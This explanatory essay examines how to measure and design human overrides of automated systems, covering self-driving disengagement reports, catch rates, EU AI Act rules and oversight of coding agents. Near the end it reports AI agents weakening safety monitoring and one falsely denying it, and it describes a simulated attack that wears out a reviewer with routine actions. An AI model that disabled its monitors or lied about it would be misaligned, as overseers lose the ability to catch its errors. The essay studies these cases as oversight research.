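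Those rates were a poor basis for comparing companies because each company chose its own cars, routes and conditions. A company that practised on quiet suburban roads could report fewer disengagements than one with better technology in the centre of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the companies' disengagement reports as a leading example of monitoring data that people misread as a ranking.

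Some companies also left out takeovers that they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The lowest rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 takeovers per million miles, but a company could lower its rate by classing more takeovers as unnecessary.

The reports covered testing but not commercial service, which requires a separate deployment permit, so a company's best cars could be missing from the figures. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, nearly half of them without a test driver in the car to take over.

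Human drivers started most disengagements, so the rate partly reflected drivers' decisions. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) cites an analysis of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, 75% of which were initiated by people. In 2022 and 2023 the share was 86%. The paper finds that disengagements became less common even as the cars drove further, and describes this as possible evidence of better technology.

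*A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that override rates predict safety well. In Google's reports for 2014 to 2019, automatic disengagements, in which the car gave up control, became rarer as the miles accumulated, while disengagements by the driver became slightly more frequent. The car may have got better at driving, or the drivers may have learned which situations it handled badly and taken over before it could fail. In the second case, automatic disengagements would have become rarer even if the car had not changed. The paper suggests that both explanations are partly true. It also had to assume that Google's categories, "failure detection" and "safe operation", matched automatic and manual disengagements respectively.

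### Whether disengagements tracked crashes

There is little evidence that disengagement rates tracked crashes, and with so few crashes, a link would have been hard to detect. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports only 124 crashes alongside the 159,840 disengagements, or about one for every 1,300. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found a strong correlation between accidents and miles driven in autonomous mode. This is mainly because a car that drives further has more chances to crash.

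Most of the crashes are also poor evidence of how well the car was driving. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* covers 259 crashes up to June 2020. The other party was at fault in 229 of them, often for rear-ending the self-driving car. The car was in autonomous mode and at fault in just two, which is too few to relate to the disengagement rates of dozens of companies.

Sometimes a disengagement and a crash were part of the same event. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 41 crashes that involved a disengagement. In 19, the driver had taken over as a precaution, and in 16, someone nearby was driving or behaving recklessly. Some of these disengagements never appeared in the companies' disengagement reports. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. A simple count of disengagements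 would give that shutdown the same weight as a driver taking over because a cyclist looked unsteady.

### What California requires instead

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that dropped disengagement reports. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report several kinds of event separately.

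| Report | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because the driving system has malfunctioned or degraded |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | A test car loses at least 3 m/s (7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more |
| Police notice | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation |
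| Crash | The car has a crash that federal rules require the company to report |

Under the California DMV's testing rules, companies must report the miles their self-driving cars drive and every takeover in response to a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover. Most of the new reporting became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is still very little data to compare with crashes.

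The system-failure report still depends on the test driver. A driver who senses trouble early may take over before any malfunction appears, and the company may then class the takeover as a precaution. A driver who doesn't notice a malfunction won't take over, so no system failure is reported. The other reports depend less on the driver's judgement. A sensor can measure hard braking even when the driver isn't paying attention, although an alert driver can prevent some of it. If a company reported fewer system failures but more hard braking, the state would have good reason to look into what its test drivers were doing.

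### Interpreting a rise or a fall

In the earlier model, two reviewers with the same override rate had very different catch rates. A change in one reviewer's override rate is also ambiguous. The more careful reviewer overrode 5% of outputs when the machine was wrong 2% of the time. Suppose his override rate falls to 3.4%, while he still overrides the same share of correct outputs. He could be catching a smaller share of the machine's errors, or the machine could be making fewer errors.

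| Per 10,000 decisions | Before | Better machine | Less attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 5.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 | 180 |

The override rate is the same even though the number of missed errors differs by a factor of 90. A rise in the rate is no easier to interpret, because the machine may have got worse, the reviewer may be catching more of its errors, or he may have started rejecting good outputs.

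The override rate becomes useful when the machine's error rate is known. If tests show that the machine is wrong 2% of the time and people override 0.5% of its outputs, they catch at most a quarter of its errors, even if every override is correct. This is only an upper limit, and it is often too high to help. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts, so if fewer than 3% of the proposed commands are dangerous, users could in principle be catching all of them. Anthropic's planted-command test suggests that they catch far fewer.

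A change in the rate can also be informative when the people and the tasks stay the same but the machine changes on a known date. Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial system in May 2015. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and staff overrode some types more often. The hospital had tailored the old alerts to be specific, and the new software lacked that tailoring. Much the same doctors were treating much the same kinds of patients, so the new alerts were the likeliest reason for the change. (The new system also showed its alerts at a different point in the ordering process, which may have contributed.)

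The timing of a change in the override rate can help identify its cause. A software update affects everyone at once, whereas attention tends to fade over a session or over months of uneventful work. If the rate drops on the day of an update, a change in the machine is the first explanation to check. If it drops during every shift and recovers the next morning, the reviewers are probably getting tired. This evidence is not conclusive, because an update can also change what reviewers see and how much they trust the machine.

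Under stable conditions it is tempting to go further and calculate the machine's error rate from the override rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

where r is the override rate, f the false override rate and c the catch rate. With r at 3.44%, f at 3.27% and c at 90%, the machine is wrong 0.2% of the time. But if f is really 3.0%, the answer is 0.5%. When the machine is good, nearly all overrides are false ones, so a slight misjudgement of f can more than double the estimate.

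Treating approvals as evidence of quality may do further harm if developers train their agents on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. For example, if careless users approve a risky shortcut, an agent that learns from their approvals may take it more often.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to insert wrong outputs among the real ones and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers override. The testers know the right answers in advance, so this method avoids the selective labels problem. A planted output must do no harm if a reviewer approves it, which is easy to arrange for a permission prompt but much harder for a prescription or a chemical reactor, where a simulator is usually safer.

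The sample has to be large enough. Suppose reviewers truly catch 50% of a certain kind of error, and a test plants 100 of them. The standard error of the measured catch rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is accurate to about plus or minus 10 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, cutting it to 5 points takes about 384 cases. Anthropic's test had 1,053, which put its 13.6% catch rate within about 2 points.

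Small tests can be falsely reassuring. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 83%. Comparing two teams takes more cases than measuring one. With 100 cases each, the difference between their catch rates is uncertain by about 14 points, which is too much to reliably distinguish a team that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 60%. A four-in-five chance of detecting that difference requires nearly 400 cases per team.

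These figures also assume that every case is independent. If five reviewers see 20 planted errors each, one careless reviewer affects 20 results. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between reviewers, the 100 cases are worth only about 34 independent ones, and the margin grows from 10 points to 17. For the same total number of cases, testing more reviewers on fewer cases each gives a smaller margin.

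Planting test cases takes up reviewers' time, and results for any one person accumulate slowly. If one prompt in 200 is a test and a programmer answers 50 prompts a day, collecting 100 results takes 400 working days. Most organisations will therefore have to measure teams rather than individuals. They also need someone to write realistic cases, keep them away from live systems and tell reviewers afterwards which cases were tests, so that nobody investigates a problem that doesn't exist.

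People adapt to being tested, too. They may learn to recognise planted cases by their style, or warn one another, and then catch the tests while missing real errors. They may also reject anything unusual to be safe, which raises both the catch rate and the false override rate, so a test should track both. Basing the cases on errors the system has really made, and retiring each case after use, should make them harder to recognise.

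Testing reviewers with planted errors can raise the catch rate being measured, even when the errors are perfectly disguised, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If one real output in 1,000 is wrong and a test adds one planted error per 200 outputs, reviewers meet errors about six times as often as before. An organisation that continues to plant errors may keep some of this improvement, but one that runs a single test should expect a lower catch rate afterwards.

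### Auditing real decisions

Planted cases test only whether people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An organisation also needs experts to review a random sample of real decisions, including both overrides and approvals. This review shows how often people override something that was fine and which errors they approve.

Drug-alert research provides a model for such reviews. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from the prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. Two reviewers, who weren't told any prescriber's override rate, judged the cases and agreed almost perfectly. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

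Oversampling some people or some kinds of decision makes an audit more efficient, but the results then need weighting. Suppose overrides are 5% of all decisions and an auditor examines 200 overrides and 200 approvals. If he pools the 400 cases, overrides make up half his sample, and their errors count far too heavily. He should calculate the error rate in each group, then weight the rate for overrides by 5% and the rate for approvals by 95%.

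Random review of approvals works badly when missed errors are rare. The careful reviewer in the earlier model approved 9,500 outputs, of which 20 were wrong. An auditor who checked 200 of those approvals at random would most likely find no errors, which would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.8%, or about 174 missed errors. Even if the auditor knew that the reviewer had caught 180 errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 100%. Planted cases narrow the range much faster. The auditor can also concentrate on risky approvals, such as commands that delete files, as long as he weights the results and still checks some routine approvals.

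What an organisation needs to measure depends on what it wants from its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together do better than either would alone. A catch rate measures error detection. To show that reviewers improve on the system, an organisation also has to measure the harm caused by their false overrides.

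### Outcomes by reviewer and workload

The final check is whether less harm occurs. An organisation can assign cases to reviewers at random and compare each reviewer's harm per 1,000 decisions, much as economists compared bail judges. Without random assignment, the best reviewers may have the highest harm rates because managers send them the hardest cases.

Measuring the effect of workload needs similar care. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session, but this may be partly because the people still answering prompts by then differed from those who had stopped. Randomly assigning each person, before the session begins, to see the planted command early or late would remove most of this doubt if few people leave before the late one appears. About 100 early and 100 late cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's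 test.

Serious harm is often too rare to measure this way. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in severe crashes between drivers or systems takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. An organisation with fewer decisions will have to rely mainly on planted cases and audits, and use its few serious incidents to find kinds of error to plant.

The company that runs a system usually has the most complete logs, but it may also have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which could use its own mileage data to compare its cars with human drivers better than public crash reports allowed. They ask companies to disclose their definitions and assumptions and to allow independent replication where possible, though they don't treat company studies as invalid. For an AI agent, that would mean publishing how the testers chose the planted commands, who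 saw them and when, and how many harmless commands the same people rejected.

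## Rules and designs that decide who may override, and when

A company that has measured how well its reviewers catch errors can choose which decisions to let them override. European law, by contrast, requires that people be able to override certain AI systems, whether or not anyone has measured how well they do it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override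 or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a stop in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Suppose two reviewers make mistakes independently. If each accepted 20% of false matches, roughly as the volunteers in the earlier face-matching experiment did with the hardest pairs, both would accept 4%. If each rejected a third of genuine matches, as the volunteers did, both would confirm 44%. But near-identical faces will tend to fool both reviewers, so the share of false matches they both accept would be higher than 4%.

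Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

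The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. AI meant solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience no longer counts as one, so a plant optimiser or a smart thermostat would usually fall outside Article 14. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list of high-risk uses either.

*Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not expressly require them to count overrides or show that overrides improve outcomes. A regulator could still argue that people who catch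 almost no errors are not overseeing the system "effectively".

It is unclear how anyone would prove compliance with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseers have had training and that a stop button exists, or researchers could test whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap but could approve an arrangement that doesn't work. The tests need specialists, may not carry over to other workplaces, and may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus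 on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), only contracts are likely to settle whether a human fallback is real until late 2027.

### Green's criticism and the replies

Lawmakers required human oversight well before the AI Act. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects the public.

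An agency can get around the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Letting people override outputs does little good if they tend to override the wrong ones, as most of the reviewed research found. "Meaningful" oversight has no agreed definition, and the measures meant to produce it have a poor record. Explanations, for instance, can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

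Some of the guidance goes further and treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This turns the override rate into a target. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewers override 5% of its outputs to look independent, at least four in five of those overrides are mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a right to override makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and then blame somebody else. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green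 points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it and include evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

One reply is that Green's evidence concerns typical reviewers under typical conditions. Allegheny County's hotline workers, for example, caught faulty scores, and merchants' overrides raised profits on newer products. Green accepts that better design could help and calls its limits an open empirical question. He mentions asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, and requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override.

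In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person without whom no decision can take effect from one who can change the course of a process that otherwise runs by itself. Europe's data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions, seems to require the first kind of involvement, and a rubber stamp may satisfy it. On their reading, Article 14 requires the second kind, and a person who is prepared and able to intervene. This reading answers the complaint about rubber stamps in principle, but not Green's doubt about whether people can do the job.

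Part of the dispute is over what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces an output. Gaube and colleagues include real-time correction, but also a systemic layer, where staff look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Much of what they add resembles the institutional oversight Green wants.

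His remedy has a drawback that he discusses less. If an agency may not use an algorithm until it has proof that the oversight works, its staff keep making decisions as before, and no one has required proof that their way works. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a long delay there could also do harm.

### Permits for switching off protection

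Process plants have long restricted the most dangerous kind of intervention, bypassing a safety function. Under IEC 61511, the industry's main standard for safety systems, each bypass must be authorised and recorded. The plant may keep running during the bypass only if other measures provide enough protection. In a typical permit system, the operator states which device to bypass, why, and for how long. A supervisor signs, and someone may have to watch an independent gauge with a manual trip within reach. When the permit expires, the operator restores the device or applies again.

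The time limit matters because a good interlock rarely fails. Suppose one fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If operators bypass it for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, the chance that it won't act when needed roughly doubles. For an interlock that fails once in 1,000 occasions, nine hours of bypass a year has the same effect. This assumes that dangerous conditions are no more likely during a bypass, but they may be, since operators often bypass interlocks during start-up, as they did at the Bayer plant in West Virginia.

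The evidence for permits comes mostly from accidents where people worked without a permit or got around it, so it doesn't show how many accidents permits prevent. A permit can also become a formality. If operators need the same bypass at every start-up, a supervisor will soon sign without thinking, and nobody will fix the heater or valve that makes the bypass necessary. A sensible rule would let a plant renew a permit only a few times before it has to repair the fault.

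Coding agents have only part of this. The single retry in OpenAI's Codex resembles a single-use permit, but users can turn the checks off altogether without giving a reason or adding any other protection.

### Small adjustments

Requiring a permit for every override would be excessive for ordinary working systems. An alternative is to let people make only small changes to the output.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how students would rank on a standardised maths test. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. The size of the permitted change made little difference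 in a further experiment, so people seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast better on average, because more of them used the model.

A limit of this kind caps both the damage from a bad override and the benefit of a good one. Someone allowed to move a forecast by 2 points can't correct one that is 40 points off. A shop could get around this by letting merchants make small changes to an order freely but asking for a reason, such as news from a supplier, before a large one. Limiting the size of a change doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, like whether to run a command that deletes a database, because they can't be adjusted by degrees.

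The experiments were also short, so they don't show whether people would still be content with a small adjustment after a year of using the model at work.

### Advice for people who won't always take it

A designer can also adjust a system's advice to allow for people overriding it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows each recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise makes their own usual decision. They prove that advice designed to be followed every time can then be arbitrarily worse than no advice.

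An invented example shows why. An optimiser can advise an operator to raise the feed to a unit now and the cooling an hour later. If he does both, the plant gains 100. If he raises the feed but not the cooling, it loses 60. The optimiser could instead recommend a single safe change worth 40. If p is the chance that he follows each piece of advice, the two-step plan is worth on average

p × (100 × p − 60 × (1 − p))

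and the single change is worth 40 × p.

| Chance of following each step | Two-step plan | Single change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 40 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 24 |
| 30% | −3.6 | 12 |

The two-step plan is better only if he follows more than 62.5% of the advice. Below 37.5%, it is worse than saying nothing.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show how to compute recommendations that are guaranteed to do at least as well as current practice. These mathematical results depend on how the person is modeled. The basic model assumes that people ignore advice at random, but a real operator may have a reason that the system could learn from. Designers also risk going too far and producing a system that recommends only what people would have done without it.

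### Asking less often

A designer can choose which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Turan (2026) simulated this choice in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents, most of them picked because they were hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

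The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of reviews, its catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. Lowering the threshold therefore sends the reviewer more dangerous actions but lowers the share it catches.

| Reviews before he tires | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
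|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe in all three cases. But Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it in people. Without fatigue, escalating everything would be the safest policy by construction, so the simulation only shows what follows from one plausible assumption. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer planted commands later in their sessions, but they started far below 100%. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas most actions in ordinary use are harmless. The figures of 64% and 72% therefore don't indicate how many prompts a real product should show.

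Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100. With around 250, the attacker did equally well against both guards, so escalating less delays the attack but doesn't stop an attacker who can send more actions.

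Claude Code's auto mode goes much further than Turan's policies and seldom asks the user for permission. When the guard blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach or asks the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Scattered false alarms would rarely trigger this. At the 0.4% rate at which the guard blocked ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. A run of blocks more likely means that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the guard is wrongly blocking something the user allowed. The user can often tell which, so it makes sense to ask them at that point.

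The weakness of this fallback is that it brings back the permission prompts that people approve by reflex, just after the session has given reason for concern. Anthropic partly addresses this with "hard denies", actions that the guard is designed never to approve, such as sending private data outside. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

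### Penalties for overriding

Whether people override depends on more than formal rules. In an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, workers received recommendations from an AI and could follow or ignore them. Managers then saw the results and adjusted the workers' bonuses. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports that managers cut the bonuses of workers who had ignored the AI, even when those workers had made better decisions.

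Suppose an AI recommends one of two options, and a worker earns 10 for choosing correctly. She should override the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If her manager takes away 2 for any override, she gains from overriding only when she is more than 60% sure the AI is wrong. If he takes away 8, she has to be more than 90% sure.

This removes the overrides she was least sure of, so her override precision rises and her catch rate falls. That might be an improvement where people override far too much and each mistake is small. It is dangerous where errors are rare and severe, because a worker who thinks there is even a 5% chance that a command will wipe a database has good reason to stop it. A worker who expects no thanks for finding an error also has less reason to look for one.

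A flat penalty also falls equally on good and bad overseers. The best bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, so it would have penalized them just as much. Staff may also be blamed for following a system as well as for overriding it, since Detroit's investigators got into trouble for trusting the machine. It would be fairer to use audits and planted test cases to judge people on what they could have known at the time, and to protect anyone who reasonably but mistakenly stops a system.

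### Why average accuracy isn't enough

The main argument against restricting overrides is that average accuracy is a poor guide to the failures people most need to prevent. A system that is right 99.9% of the time may beat any reviewer on ordinary cases, yet the one case in a thousand it gets wrong could matter more than all the others combined. Trials seldom include enough such cases to show how either the system or the reviewer handles them.

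Errors can also happen at the same time. If 1,000 offices each use an independent system that is wrong 1% of the time, about ten offices get a wrong answer to any given question. If they all use copies of the same system, they may all get the same wrong answer at once. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but a thousand simultaneous errors can overwhelm whatever was meant to handle mistakes. A thousand human reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

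The evidence from plants is least helpful when the fault lies in a system's goal. A temperature controller has no goal beyond its setpoint. Its readings can mislead an operator if its sensor fails, but not because he is about to switch it off. An AI agent, however, can take actions that affect its own supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

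These two cases undermine the override model's assumption that the catch rate depends only on the reviewer. If an agent's error is to disable the monitor, the error itself lowers the chance that anyone will catch it, and a reviewer who does well on planted commands could still miss it entirely. A company that removed people's power to intervene because they had a poor record on ordinary errors could therefore lose its last defence against errors of this kind. Two cases don't establish how common such behaviour is, or that the agents had any lasting aim.

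### Stopping a system and correcting it

This is a good argument for keeping the power to stop a system, but a much weaker one for asking people to approve every action. An agent misleading its user could split a harmful task into steps that each look routine, and a tired user would approve them one by one.

Article 14 lists the power to correct individual outputs separately from the power to stop the system. Routine corrections happen many times a day, so the harm from even a small rate of mistaken ones adds up, while stops are rare. If an unnecessary stop wastes $1,000 of work and a justified one prevents a loss of $1 million, stopping saves money on average as long as more than about one stop in 1,000 is justified. An organisation can therefore limit case-by-case overrides, which have been shown to do harm, and still let almost anyone stop the system.

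By the same reasoning, one worried person should be enough to halt an agent, but a second person could check the cause before it restarts. Switching off a guard should be harder still, because that removes protection.

Stopping a system is safe only if it leads to a safe state, a condition included in Article 14. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor still needed it. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Designers have to decide in advance what the system should finish, undo or hand over when someone stops it.

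Some events also happen too fast for a person to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Similarly, a person can deny a coding agent access to the production database from the start.

A stop button also depends on someone knowing when to press it. The button, and the logs and alarms that would prompt a person to use it, must run where the agent has no permission to change them. Industrial plants test their safety interlocks on a schedule because a device that seldom acts can fail unnoticed. Organisations that run AI agents could likewise stop a working agent from time to time and check that it halts, that its half-finished work is recoverable, and that the record of what it did is complete.
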